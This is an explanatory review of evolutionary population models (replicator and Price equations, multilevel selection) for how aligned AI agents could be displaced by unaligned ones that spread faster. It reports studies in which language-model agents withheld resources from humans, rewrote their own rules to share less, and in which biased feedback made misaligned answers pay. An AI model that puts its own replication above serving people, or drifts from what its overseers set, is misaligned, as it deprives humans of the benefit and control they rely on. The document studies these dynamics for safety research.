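# Population models of how AI agents' values change under selection

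## What do these models count as a population of AI agents?

Population models of AI values take their mathematics from evolutionary biology. They treat AI systems as a population in which some members leave more copies and successors than others, and they track how common a behaviour becomes over repeated rounds of copying. That behaviour is mostly alignment, which here means acting in ways that benefit humans and usually makes the agent spread less. Researchers can use such a model to estimate how long aligned agents would last if unaligned ones spread slightly faster. They first have to define what the population consists of, which is less obvious for software than for animals.

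The idea predates current AI systems. Farmer and Belin (1991), in *Artificial Life*, expected humans to design organisms that would then evolve very fast, because their reproduction would be partly under conscious control. Dan Hendrycks gave the worry its current form in 2023. EleutherAI's *Dynamical models of AI governability* summarizes him as arguing that uncooperative AI systems will probably propagate themselves better than cooperative ones. EleutherAI, a research group with its own model, treats whether they will as an open question.

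### The three conditions for natural selection

Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's argument to three conditions: individuals in a population differ from one another, the different kinds survive and reproduce at different rates, and parents resemble their offspring in how much they contribute to later generations. Any population that meets all three will evolve by natural selection, even if its members are not organisms.

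Lewontin's conditions don't specify how traits are inherited, so inheritance can be genetic or cultural. They also don't require scarcity. Two strains of bacteria growing in more broth than they can use still undergo selection if one divides faster. So neither software's lack of genes nor the world's growing supply of computing power is an objection to the AI models.

Inheritance is the easiest condition to meet. A neural network's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers set during training, and anyone who has the file containing them can copy it exactly. Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on new data, also supplies variation, because the resulting models keep much of the parent and change some of it. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) traced such family trees among 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, a site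 where developers share their work. Models in the same family shared more traits than models from different families. But siblings tended to resemble each other more than a parent resembled its child, unlike in ordinary asexual reproduction. Laufer and colleagues attribute this to fast, directed mutations. Because they took the traits from metadata and developers' descriptions of their models, the study is good evidence that AI lineages have inheritance in general, but hardly any evidence about whether values are inherited.

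A model can also inherit from an older one without receiving its weights. In distillation, developers train a new model on an older model's outputs. Something similar can happen by accident through published text. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (2026) proves that a model which learns to predict the next word of a body of text recovers the word probabilities in that text if it can represent them, and otherwise settles on the nearest approximation. If someone filtered the text before publication, the later model picks up the filter's effect without running the filter. The architecture makes little difference here, since a statistical table of three-word sequences and a small neural network move towards the same probabilities.

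That leaves differences in reproduction, which come from competition for users, money and computing power. Companies run more copies of the AI systems that sell and retire the rest. Lo and Zhao (2026) point out in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* that this can happen without any AI system intending to reproduce.

A population can have inheritance and variation without showing selection. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) describes a small language model that copies itself and passes on its variations, using a "genome" written by a much larger model. The experimenters saw no selection with their first replicator because it copied itself too well to leave room for improvement, so they had to build a deliberately bad copier to test for selection.

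Scholars disagree about how close AI is to evolving outside human control. *Evolvable AI*, by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which humans set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment. The philosopher Maarten Boudry objected that they had overstated how near a dangerous Darwinian regime is. Their *Reply to Boudry* (2026) opens with the precautionary principle, which addresses how to act under uncertainty but not how near such a regime is. Rana and Singh, in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (2026), find the distinction useful but want measurable thresholds before regulators apply it. The three conditions can't supply those thresholds, because a breeder's choices meet them as well as an open market does.

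### From biological terms to AI ones

The models share a few terms. *Fitness* is the average number of copies a type of agent leaves in the next generation, though some models use computing power or amount of use instead of copies. The *selection coefficient*, s, is the proportional gap in fitness between two types. For example, if aligned agents leave 95 copies for every 100 left by unaligned ones, s is 0.05. A *generation* is one round of copying and selection, such as a cycle of training and deployment. A *lineage* is an AI system and its descendants, whether copies or successors. Farmer and Belin observed that in living things the ability to evolve belongs to the lineage rather than to any one organism. The *aligned share* is the fraction of the population that is aligned or acts in the aligned way. Given s, the length of a generation and a starting share, the replicator equation (a type's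 share grows in proportion to how far its fitness exceeds the average) gives the time aligned agents take to fall to any given share.

Most of those definitions refer to copies or fractions of something they leave unspecified. Biologists can usually fill in "organisms", but modellers of AI have to choose the unit. Lo and Zhao set out their choices in a table of correspondences, which is roughly as follows.

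| Term in the model | In biology | In Lo and Zhao's AI population |
|---|---|---|
| Individual | Organism | A fixed quantum of compute, enough to run one copy of a reference model |
| Generation | Lifespan | One training and deployment cycle, from months to a year |
| Offspring | Number of descendants | Instances carried into the next cycle |
| Type | Heritable behaviour | Policy (how the system acts), with heritability a matter of design |
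| Systematic risk | Shared environment | Correlated failure of shared weights, data, hardware or infrastructure |
| Environment | Habitat | Markets, energy and hardware supply, law, the human population |
| Generations per human generation | One | 25 to 120 today |

In the first row, an individual is a slice of compute, not a trained model or a running agent. A system that needs eight times the compute of the reference model counts as eight individuals, so population size is an amount of compute. Lo and Zhao assume that the individuals in a lineage choose their actions independently, which they concede is only an approximation when several of them make up one large model. The figure in the last row comes from dividing a human generation of 25 to 30 years by cycles of three months to a year.

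### Other choices of unit

That choice is optional, and other modellers make different ones. The same two authors' companion paper, *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026), has another table, in which selection acts among candidate models or agents, and reproductive success means passing evaluation and staying in use. Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, count active AI systems. Copying a file of weights or acquiring another machine increases their population only once it results in another running system that can help to add more. They count an agent that directs several subagents only once if the whole group works as a single system, whereas in the table above the same group would count as as many individuals as its compute allowed.

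Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, counts programs, weights them by their abundance, and defines fitness as the computing resources that humans allocate to a program's descendants. His programs design their own successors and no program ever reappears, so only a trait, which he defines as a property that each program either has or lacks, can gain share from one generation to the next. Dalla Riva (2026), in *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*, counts lineages of models, and the trait is which features of the world a model distinguishes. His results about selection hold only under explicit assumptions of heredity, variation and selection, and the same is true of the rest of this literature.

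EleutherAI counts the labour that goes into building the next AI systems, rather than agents. On its scale, AI labour equals human labour if removing the AI labour would roughly halve progress. It reasonably judges cooperation task by task, since a model that acts uncooperatively 5% of the time is neither cooperative nor uncooperative overall. Turnover happens when major models are released, about once every six months, and each release replaces about half of what shapes behaviour in the training pipeline. By contrast, *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (Rainey, 2023) treats a human and an AI device together as a single evolving unit. The AI half reproduces when someone copies the parents' algorithms onto a child's device, so a generation would last as long as a human one.

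The choice of what to count can reverse the answer. Suppose two model families, A and B, each run 100 copies, and every copy completes ten tasks a day. A acts in the aligned way in 90% of its tasks and B in 40%; in the cruder counts, A is classed as aligned and B as unaligned. A's copies are large and use 8 units of compute each, while B's use 2. A's developer then replaces its 100 large copies with 300 small ones that use 1 unit each, while B stays the same. The small copies behave identically to the large ones and also complete ten tasks a day.

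| What one counts | Aligned share before | Aligned share after |
|---|---|---|
| Model families | 50% | 50% |
| Running copies | 50% | 75% |
| Compute | 80% | 60% |
| Tasks done in the aligned way | 65% | 77.5% |

No agent's values changed. The number of copies of A tripled while the number of copies of B stayed the same, but A's compute fell to 37.5% of its former level, which is a very large selection coefficient of 0.625 against alignment. Two researchers could report opposite results from the same records, without either making an arithmetic error, if one counted copies and the other counted compute.

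Which unit is right depends on the question. Compute or work done is the better guide to how much influence aligned agents have. The number of separate lineages matters more for the effects of chance, since a million copies of one model amount to a single draw if one flaw or business decision can remove them all. Selection may also run in opposite directions at two levels. In Lewontin's example, the fungus *Aspergillus*, a mutant component of the cell outreproduces the normal one inside each organism, but an organism with only the mutant dies. Similarly, self-serving agents could win out inside companies while companies full of them failed. A model that counted only agents would leave out the selection between companies.

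Modelers also choose the length of a generation, and that choice can matter as much. When humans help AI lineages only by restoring them after failures, Lo and Zhao find that selection sustains an aligned share of at most p/c, where p is the chance per cycle of a failure that hits a whole lineage and c is the fraction of a cycle's resources that alignment uses. They add in a footnote that this limit depends on how one defines a generation. Suppose such failures come once in ten years on average, and alignment uses a fifth of the resources in every cycle. With yearly cycles, the limit is 0.1/0.2, or 50%. With three-month cycles, p drops to about 0.025 and the limit to 12.5%, although failures still come once in ten years on average.

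### What "value" means in these models

A value in these models is a heritable tendency to behave in a certain way. For Lo and Zhao, it is the probability, f, that an instance takes the aligned action (giving up some of its resources to provide a service to humans) rather than the self-directed one (putting everything into its own replication). They call f the aligned share because, in a large lineage, it is also the fraction of instances that take the aligned action. The term here describes a single lineage rather than a whole population, and the difference can matter. If every lineage has f = 0.5, the population takes the aligned action half of the time. The same is true if half the individuals belong to lineages with f = 1 and the rest to lineages with f = 0. But only the second population varies between lineages, so only there can selection change the population's share of aligned actions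 before a mutation occurs.

EleutherAI defines behaviour as uncooperative if sufficiently mature audits, looking back at an older model, would flag it, and if it tends to instil behaviour with the same two properties in successors. The second condition is needed because misbehaviour that has no effect on later systems cannot accumulate by selection. EleutherAI nevertheless calibrates its model as if all observed misbehaviour propagated itself, while saying that this is not true today. If only a small part of observed misbehaviour ever propagates itself, the uncooperative pool stays small.

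These population models do not depend on whether AI systems want anything. Harris considers talk of intentions unhelpful for his purposes. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, defines values as systematic preferences and argues that language models have no autonomous goals, because their goals come from users' prompts and they lack an organism's drive to keep itself going. He may well be right, but a systematic preference that passes to successors can become more or less common whether or not a goal lies behind it, just as the faster bacteria spread without wanting to divide. His argument does bear on the supply of variants, since agents that act to preserve themselves may be rare to begin with if language models have no drive of their own to do so.

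The drawback of a behavioural definition is that somebody has to observe the behaviour. EleutherAI's model implies that newer audits will find more misbehaviour in the same AI model than older audits did, and the group found support for this in reports that the AI developer Anthropic publishes about its models. The measured share of aligned agents may therefore fall from one year's audits to the next even if the agents haven't changed.

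## How fast does a fitness difference displace aligned agents?

A competitive disadvantage can take from a few months to more than two centuries to displace aligned agents, depending mainly on its size and the length of a generation. Modellers calculate this time with the replicator equation. According to *Replicator Dynamics*, an online textbook chapter, Taylor and Jonker first presented the equation formally in 1978, building on John Maynard Smith's use of game theory in biology.

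### The replicator equation

In its discrete form, the equation updates each type's share once per generation:

next share = present share × fitness ÷ average fitness of the population

Harris uses the same step for AI programs, and then adds the changes that programs make when they design their successors. Without those changes, the case of two types is simple. Let x be the aligned share, and give unaligned agents a fitness of 1 and aligned agents a fitness of 1 − s. The next aligned share is x(1 − s) divided by the average fitness, and the next unaligned share is (1 − x) divided by the same average. Dividing the first by the second removes the average:

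x′/(1 − x′) = (1 − s) × x/(1 − x)

Each generation multiplies the odds of aligned to unaligned agents by 1 − s. A population that is 99% aligned has odds of 99 to 1. With s = 0.05, the odds fall to about 94 to 1 after one generation and 89 to 1 after two.

Only the ratio of the two fitnesses affects how fast the aligned share falls, because average fitness cancels out. LibreTexts' *One-Locus Models of Selection* makes this point for genes. Growth of the whole population therefore makes no difference. If each unaligned agent leaves 2 copies and each aligned one leaves 1.9, the number of aligned agents nearly doubles every generation, while their share falls exactly as it would in a population of fixed size. Counting aligned agents during a boom in computing power would therefore show growth and miss the decline in their share.

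The logarithm of the odds falls by the same amount, −ln(1 − s), in every generation, so the share of aligned agents follows an S-curve. With s = 0.05, a population that starts at 99% aligned loses only 0.05 of a percentage point in the first generation, but about 1.3 points per generation near 50%. The fall from 99% to 90% takes 47 generations, and the fall from 90% to 50% takes only 43. Barton (2016) describes the same pattern from the invader's side. A type that starts at one in 100,000 with a 1% advantage needs roughly 1,150 generations to become at all common, and then replaces its rival much faster.

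Real companies copy and retire agents all the time, and not in synchronized rounds. For that case there is a continuous form, which Traulsen and Hauert (2008), in *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics*, write as

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ(πᵢ − ⟨π⟩)

where xᵢ is the share of type i, πᵢ is its fitness and ⟨π⟩ is the average. With two types and a constant difference s, the aligned share changes at the rate −s·x(1 − x). This gives an S-curve again, with log-odds that fall by s per unit of time. For small s the two forms almost coincide (at s = 0.05, the discrete version loses 0.0513 per generation).

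### How long displacement takes

A straight line makes the timing easy. The number of generations is the distance the log-odds have to fall, divided by how far they fall in each generation:

t = [logit(start) − logit(end)] / −ln(1 − s)

A fall from 99% to 50% aligned lowers the log-odds from ln 99, or about 4.6, to zero, which takes the following times.

| s | Generations | With six-month generations | With one-week generations |
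|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 457 | 229 years | 8.8 years |
| 0.05 | 90 | 45 years | 1.7 years |
| 0.2 | 21 | 10 years | 5 months |

These values of s are illustrations, not measurements. The table also assumes that every copy keeps its parent's values and that nobody intervenes.

Doubling the length of a generation exactly doubles the calendar time that displacement takes, and halving s roughly doubles it. The starting share matters much less, because it enters through a logarithm. With s = 0.05, a population that starts at 99% aligned takes 90 generations to reach 50%, and one that starts at 99.9% takes 135. Every further tenfold cut in the unaligned share adds another 45. Removing nine tenths of the unaligned agents at the outset therefore delays displacement only about as much as lowering s by a third.

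A selection coefficient (s) means little without its unit of time. A 5% disadvantage per week for aligned agents compounds to 74% over six months. *On measuring selection in experimental evolution* (Chevin 2010) examined nine biology articles that measured fitness in continuous time. Six gave only ratios of growth rates, so readers could not recover s per unit of time or per generation. Chevin also notes that variants can differ in generation time itself. An unaligned agent would still displace an aligned one if it left no more copies per cycle but completed its cycles faster.

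The formula can also be used to estimate s from a known change in share. LibreTexts describes a monkey infected with an HIV-like virus and treated with an antiviral drug. Within four weeks of the start of treatment, a resistant mutant rose from undetectable levels to about 65% of the virus population. If the mutant began as one copy among 150,000 and the virus went through one generation a day, the exact formula gives s ≈ 0.36 against the original strain. The common shortcut, which replaces −ln(1 − s) with s, gives 0.45, because it is accurate only when s is small.

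### When fitness depends on the mix of agents

So far s has been constant. That is plausible if alignment uses a fixed amount of computing power, but much less plausible if agents trade, compete or cooperate, because an agent's success then depends on which agents it meets. The simplest model of this is a game in which agents meet at random in pairs and receive payoffs that count as fitness.

| Payoff to | Meeting an aligned agent | Meeting an unaligned agent |
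|---|---|---|
| Aligned agent | a | b |
| Unaligned agent | c | d |

When the aligned share is x, an aligned agent earns ax + b(1 − x) on average and an unaligned one earns cx + d(1 − x). The replicator equation becomes

dx/dt = x(1 − x)[(a − c)x + (b − d)(1 − x)]

The square bracket stands where −s stood before, and it now varies with x. If it has the same sign at every share, one type wins from any starting point, as in the constant case. If it changes sign, the two types are equally fit at

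x* = (d − b)/(a − b − c + d)

If each type does better than the other when it is rare (c > a and b > d), the share of aligned agents moves towards x* from both sides and stays there as a stable mixture. If each does better when it is common (a > c and d > b), x* is a tipping point, and aligned agents take over if their share starts above it but disappear if it starts below.

The standard example of a mixture is the Hawk–Dove game, in which Doves share food and Hawks take it. In the version in *Replicator Dynamics*, a Dove gets 2 from meeting another Dove and 1 from meeting a Hawk, while a Hawk gets 3 from a Dove and nothing from another Hawk. Whether Doves start at 60% or 40% of the population, their share moves towards 50%. Hawks' advantage is 0.98 when Doves make up 99% of the population, but it shrinks to 0.2 at 60% Doves and to zero at 50%. A forecaster who measured s while Hawks were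 rare and put it into the time formula would wrongly predict a rapid and complete takeover, because Hawks spread more slowly as their advantage shrinks and stop at half the population.

Plotting the log-odds helps guard against this mistake, because a bend in the line means that s is changing, though the plot doesn't show why. Chevin observes that s can change with the population's size as well as its composition, and that telling the two apart requires experiments on each type alone as well as on the mixture.

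*Interactive Alignment* (Chassang, 2026) gives an example of a tipping point that involves AI agents. It models an economy of AI farmers who each grow either hops or barley and have to trade with a grower of the other crop to make beer. Each farmer then splits its beer between humans and the expansion of its own farm. Selfish farmers keep everything, while aligned farmers give humans a fraction h and refuse to trade with selfish ones. Chassang assumes that farmers see each other's principles before trading, so aligned farmers can recognize selfish ones. In the notation above, a = 1 − h, b = c = 0 and d = 1, so the tipping point lies at an aligned share of 1/(2 − h).

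If aligned farmers give half their beer to humans, they have to make up more than two thirds of the population to survive. At 70%, an aligned farmer has 0.35 units to invest on average and a selfish one 0.30. At 60%, the figures are 0.30 and 0.40, and the aligned farmers die out. Giving humans less lowers the threshold, but never below one half.

A majority above the threshold can withstand a few invaders, but in a small population chance can still displace it. By Chassang's formulas, with h = 0.5 and ten farmers, a single selfish mutant has a 2.6% chance of taking over an aligned population, and a single aligned mutant has a 0.005% chance of taking over a selfish one. If mutations are rare but continue in both directions, the population is selfish almost all of the time.

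Chassang also ran the economy with a language model, OpenAI's gpt-6-luna, making the decisions for 100 farms. Each farm acted on a short written constitution, which new farms inherited. Farms that started by sharing half their beer with humans and trading with anyone soon became less generous, and humans received only 14% of the beer over the whole run. A rule against trading with farms that didn't share raised that figure to 22%. Adding a second rule, against trading with farms that had no such restrictions, raised it to 27%. In the last twenty rounds, though, humans got only about 6% of the beer under all three constitutions. The agents also rewrote their constitutions between rounds, so selection was not the only cause of this decline.

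Humans got their largest share of the beer, 33%, under a constitution that relaxed its requirements when sharing became uncommon. In the mathematical version of this strategy, aligned farmers behave exactly like selfish ones while they are in the minority, so selfish farmers no longer displace them. During that time, however, humans get nothing from the aligned farmers.

Chassang assumes the payoffs in the mathematical model, but researchers can also measure them. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) measured payoffs in games between cooperative, deceptive and plain payoff-maximizing agents built on the language model Kimi-K2, then put those payoffs into the replicator equation. In one of the games, the Coin Game, the plain payoff-maximizers came to dominate from most starting mixtures, so selection usually favored neither deception nor cooperation.

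### Mattsson's model of training from human feedback

Selection can also act among behaviours during training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's responses, and training makes the preferred kind more likely. Mattsson (2025), in *An Evolutionary Perspective on AI Alignment (Student Abstract)*, treats this as a game in which two populations of model instances compete for a human judge's approval. An "aligned" response here is one that fits the prompt's intention and human values, and giving one carries no built-in disadvantage.

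Each model's payoff is how often the judge prefers its side. The table simplifies Mattsson's notation, and the first entry in each cell is model 1's payoff and the second is model 2's.

| | Model 2 aligned | Model 2 misaligned |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 aligned | u, 1 − u | 1 − ε, ε |
| Model 1 misaligned | ε, 1 − ε | v, 1 − v |

If only one response is aligned, the judge picks it with probability 1 − ε. If both are aligned or both are misaligned, the judge must choose on other grounds. Mattsson's example is two correct answers to a mathematics problem, where the judge may reward brevity or an authoritative tone. An impartial judge would have u and v near 0.5.

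With an impartial judge and an error rate of ε = 0.1, an aligned response has an advantage of 0.4 whatever the other model does, so both populations follow the S-curve to full alignment. More generally, Mattsson finds that full alignment is stable as long as the judge's bias is small enough that u and v both lie between ε and 1 − ε.

The result changes if the judge's bias against model 1's style is so strong that model 1 wins only 5% of comparisons when both responses are aligned. Model 1 then does better with misaligned responses, which win 10% of the time because of the judge's mistakes. Mattsson reports that when u and v are both below ε, training settles with model 1 misaligned and model 2 aligned.

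The payoffs don't quite support this. They lead to that resting point when u is below ε but v is above it, which means the judge's dislike of model 1 is weaker when both responses are bad. When both u and v are below ε, the populations cycle instead. Once model 1 is misaligned, model 2 gains by becoming misaligned too, since it wins nearly every comparison between similar responses. Model 1 then gains by returning to aligned responses, which differ from model 2's. Model 2 follows, and the cycle repeats. With ε = 0.1 and u = v = 0.05, the cycle runs around a point at which model 1 is aligned about 6% of the time and model 2 about 94%. The average over time is close to what Mattsson reports, and it still supports the broader conclusion that a sufficiently biased judge can make misaligned behaviour advantageous.

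Mattsson chose the replicator equation partly because it resembles gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment by which neural networks learn. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) shows that ordinary gradient ascent on a weighted mixture of behaviours only approximates the replicator equation, while a variant called natural gradient ascent matches it. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) finds replicator-type dynamics in GRPO, a reinforcement learning method for training language models, when the rewards contain no errors.

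With two behaviours and fixed rewards, ordinary gradient ascent favours the same behaviour as the replicator equation, but spreads it much more slowly when it is rare. If both are scaled to run at the same speed when the behaviour has a 50% share, gradient ascent is about 25 times slower at a 1% share. The displacement times in the table above would therefore be far too short for a rare behaviour spreading through this kind of training.

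## How does the Price equation separate selection from change in copying?

The displacement times in the last section assume that every copy keeps its parent's values. But developers usually retrain a model before then, for its next release, and retraining can change its values. The Price equation splits the change in a population's average trait into a selection term, which arises because some agents leave more successors than others, and a transmission term, which arises because successors differ from their parents.

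Price (1970) announced the equation in *Selection and Covariance* as part of a mathematical treatment of selection in general, not just of genes. One of Price's examples is a course that students with higher IQs are more likely to pass. Selection fully explains the difference in average IQ between the students who enter and those who pass, unless the course also changes students' IQs, in which case the calculation needs another term.

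### Deriving the equation

Suppose a population contains several types of agent. Type i has a share qᵢ, a fitness wᵢ and a value score zᵢ, which here runs from 0 (never acts in the aligned way) to 1 (always does). The average fitness is w̄ = Σqᵢwᵢ and the average score is z̄ = Σqᵢzᵢ. After one generation, the successors of type i make up the share

qᵢ′ = qᵢwᵢ/w̄

This looks like the replicator equation, but qᵢ′ has a slightly different meaning. As Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, explains, it is the fraction of the new population that descends from type i, whatever those descendants are now like. If zᵢ′ is their average score, the population's average changes by

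Δz̄ = Σqᵢ′zᵢ′ − Σqᵢzᵢ

The only trick is to add and subtract Σqᵢ′zᵢ, which is the average score the new population would have if every successor kept its parent's score. The change then falls into two parts:

Δz̄ = Σ(qᵢ′ − qᵢ)zᵢ + Σqᵢ′(zᵢ′ − zᵢ)

The left-hand sum is the selection term, in which shares change and scores stay fixed. The right-hand sum is the transmission term, in which scores change and the new shares stay fixed. Harris derives the equation the same way for biological organisms before turning to AI, and calls the transmission term the "mutation term".

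Biologists usually write the equation in statistical notation. Since qᵢ′ − qᵢ = qᵢ(wᵢ/w̄ − 1), it becomes

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄

where E is the average over the original population and Cov is the covariance, which is negative when agents with high scores tend to have low fitness.

For example, take three types of agent.

| Type | Share | Value score | Fitness | Share after selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
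| Mostly aligned | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.431 |
| Mixed | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.310 |
| Mostly unaligned | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.5 | 0.259 |

The average score starts at 0.67 and the average fitness is 1.16. If successors keep their parents' scores, the new average is about 0.626, so the selection term is about −0.044. Dividing the covariance between fitness and score, −0.0512, by the average fitness gives the same result. If retraining then lowers every successor's score by 0.02, the transmission term is −0.02 and the average falls by about 0.064, to 0.606.

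The Price equation assumes nothing about how agents reproduce or why their scores change. It is an identity, which is why some critics dismiss it as a tautology. The equation describes one generation exactly, but predicting the next one requires further assumptions about fitness and retraining.

### Which systems are kept, and what retraining does to them

In AI, the selection term depends on which systems developers and customers keep and scale up, and the transmission term depends on how retraining changes those systems' values. The fall in the average from 0.67 to 0.606 is not enough to tell the two apart, because the same fall would occur if all three types had equal fitness and retraining lowered every score by 0.064. Separating them requires knowing which old system each new one came from.

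The distinction matters because the two terms need different remedies. Better training data or checks after each retraining would reduce the transmission term. In the example, though, perfect retraining would prevent less than a third of the fall, because unaligned systems would still win more compute. Reducing the selection term means changing which systems get scaled up, for example by making alignment cheaper or by having buyers demand it, but this would not prevent values from being lost in retraining.

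The balance between the terms can also shift over time, because selection acts only on differences between agents and weakens as one type takes over. If the three fitnesses stay fixed, the selection term shrinks from −0.044 in the first generation to about −0.021 in the tenth, when the mostly unaligned type makes up 83% of the population. A steady retraining loss of 0.02 would then be about as large as the selection term.

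The transmission term counts only systems that leave successors. Frank (2011), in *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection*, notes that a parent that reproduces little contributes little to this term. If a laboratory ruins a model's values in an experiment and then deletes the model, it has not changed the next generation's values through transmission. If it ruins the values of its most popular model, the effect is more than proportional to that model's present share of the population.

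There is more than one way to draw the line, however. Frank's 2012 article also gives a version that measures the average change in copying without weighting it by fitness, and moves the rest into the selection term:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z′)/w̄ + E(Δz)

Suppose retraining takes 0.1 off the score of the mostly unaligned type and leaves the others unchanged. The average score falls by 0.070 either way. The standard equation assigns 0.044 to selection and 0.026 to transmission, whereas the alternative assigns 0.050 and 0.020. The alternative is handy when the retraining process is known and works the same way whatever an agent's fitness, but it also counts damage to models that nobody goes on to use. Anyone who reports that selection caused a certain percentage of a change in values should therefore name the version. (A further rearrangement leads to the breeder's equation, which people use to predict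 the results of deliberate selection.)

*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) measured something close to the transmission term by asking language models contested questions at intervals during training and classifying the answers as supportive, neutral or opposed. Fine-tuning a small Llama model on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, raised the probability of a neutral answer about immigration by 0.38, mostly in the first tenth of training. Fine-tuning the same model on Alpaca, a set of synthetic instructions, raised the probability of a neutral answer by only 0.01 but that of a supportive answer by 0.15.

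A later stage, in which models learn from preferences between pairs of answers, usually changed stances less. Bhatia and colleagues think this is because the preferred and rejected answers often expressed nearly the same values. But one method raised support on climate change by 0.27. A stance on immigration is not a measure of alignment, and these models started without any such training, so retraining a finished model may well change it less. Still, the results suggest that a uniform loss of 0.02 is a simplification, since the transmission term can be much larger and its direction depends on the data.

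The selection and transmission terms can also have opposite signs. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* models agents that learn, search among variants of themselves and pass on what they have learned, but judge their progress against the wrong target. Transmission then moves each lineage towards the wrong behaviour, and searching more widely speeds this up. Selection acts on real outcomes, so it moves the population back towards the right behaviour, though possibly very slowly. Weakening selection would be a mistake in this case, because the error comes from what the agents learn.

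The equation's idea of ancestry also fits some AI models poorly. The equation can easily handle a model distilled from two older ones by crediting each parent with a fraction of the successor. But a model that a new company trains from scratch may have no parent. Frank describes an extension by Kerr and Godfrey-Smith that adds a separate term for such newcomers. If a tenth of the next generation in the example were newcomers with an average score of 0.5, they would contribute 0.1 × (0.5 − 0.67) = −0.017 to the change in the average score. The selection and transmission terms would apply to the other nine tenths, and the total fall would be about 0.075. Improving how existing models are selected or retrained would not change the newcomers' contribution.

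### Fisher's theorem

The trait in the Price equation can be anything measurable, including fitness itself. The covariance of fitness with itself is its variance, so

Δw̄ = Var(w)/w̄ + transmission term

If successors have exactly their parents' fitness, the transmission term is zero. Variance can't be negative, so average fitness can't fall, and it rises as long as types differ in fitness. Harris derives this as a simple version of the "fundamental theorem of natural selection", which the geneticist Ronald Fisher published in 1930. (Fisher's own version concerns the additive effects of genes.)

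In the three-type example, the variance of fitness is 0.0364, so selection raises average fitness by 0.0364/1.16, from 1.16 to about 1.19. The average value score falls in the same generation. Rising fitness means only that the traits that get agents copied or given compute have become more common, and those traits may or may not be good for people.

In *Fisher's 'fundamental theorem' made clear*, Price (1972) argued that Fisher's theorem describes only the part of the change in fitness due to natural selection. Fisher counted everything else as a change in the environment, including the effects of a new mix of genes. For decades, geneticists had read the theorem as a claim about the total change in fitness and concluded that it held only under special conditions. On Price's reading, selection always improves a population's fitness for the conditions of a moment earlier, but average fitness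 measured by any fixed standard is about as likely to fall as to rise.

The same thing could happen in an AI market. Suppose customers turn against the mostly unaligned agents after the first generation, so that these agents' fitness drops from 1.5 to 0.8. Selection raised the next generation's average fitness to 1.19 under the old fitness values, but under the new ones the average is about 1.01. The theorem can also fail when copying introduces large changes. In Harris's model of AI systems that design their successors, fitness need not increase even when the environment stays the same.

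### Selection between firms and within them

AI agents work inside companies, and companies also grow and shrink. The Price equation can handle both levels because one can apply it to itself. Treat each firm as a type, with its agents' average score as its trait. A firm's score may change from one generation to the next, and that change is just the change in an average, so it has a Price equation of its own. Substituting that equation into the transmission term gives three parts:

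w̄Δz̄ = Cov(W, Z) + E[Cov(w, z) within each firm] + E(wΔz)

W and Z are a firm's average fitness and average score, with each firm weighted by its number of agents. Cov(W, Z) measures selection between firms. The middle term measures selection within firms, and the last term measures the remaining change, which comes from copying.

For example, imagine two firms with 100 agents each. Unaligned agents spread faster than aligned ones inside both firms, but the firm with more aligned agents grows much faster, perhaps because customers trust it.

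| | Aligned agents at the start | Copies per aligned agent | Copies per unaligned agent | Aligned agents afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm A | 80 of 100 (80%) | 1.5 | 2.0 | 120 of 160 (75%) |
| Firm B | 20 of 100 (20%) | 0.6 | 0.85 | 12 of 80 (15%) |
| Both firms | 100 of 200 (50%) | | | 132 of 240 (55%) |

The aligned share falls by five percentage points in each firm but rises by five points overall. In the equation, selection between firms contributes +10 points and selection within firms contributes −5. The transmission term is zero because successors keep their parents' values here. An audit of each firm would therefore show the opposite trend from an audit of the whole industry.

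If fitnesses stay the same in every generation, the overall aligned share peaks at about 58% after two generations and falls below half after five. By then firm B has almost disappeared, so selection has little difference between firms to act on, while unaligned agents keep spreading inside firm A. Selection between firms can protect alignment for longer only if something keeps restoring differences between firms, such as new firms that start with mostly aligned agents. It would offer no protection if every firm had the same mix of agents, for instance because they all bought them from one supplier.

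The boundary between selection and transmission also depends on the level of analysis. Suppose a developer retrains a model by making fifty candidate versions and releasing the one that scores best. The resulting change in values counts as transmission if the population is the released models, but mostly as selection if it is the candidates. In the second case, a better test for choosing between candidates may correct an unwanted change. *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (Frank, 2025) extends this analysis to the training of a single network. As a population narrows to a single set of parameters, selection becomes a force in the direction that improves performance, and a measure of curvature replaces the population's variance. Effects such as momentum, which carries earlier adjustments forward, go into a separate "bias" term that corresponds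 to transmission.

### Harré's model of firms that use AI

*From Firms to Computation* (Harré, 2025) applies the multilevel form of the Price equation to companies in which humans and AI agents work together. The trait is performance, such as productivity or accuracy, rather than alignment. Fitness is the ability to persist and gain influence. An AI system's fitness is how often people use it and how much compute it gets, and a person's is their promotions and budget.

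Harré's basic equation has a term for selection between groups and one for selection within them, but none for transmission. *Chemical Heredity as Group Selection at the Molecular Level* (2018), which applies the same mathematics to collections of molecules, includes all three. Omitting the transmission term is harmless only if the agents' performance stays the same from one round to the next. That condition is hard to reconcile with Harré's description of AI agents that adapt within milliseconds, in firms whose rules change over months or years. In such firms, the transmission term could easily be the largest of the three.

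An extended Price equation separates selection among a group's humans from selection among its AI agents. It also adds two cross terms. One links the fitness of humans to the performance of the AI they work with, and the other links the fitness of AI to the performance of its human partners. A positive link could arise, for example, if a company gave its best AI tools to its most successful employees.

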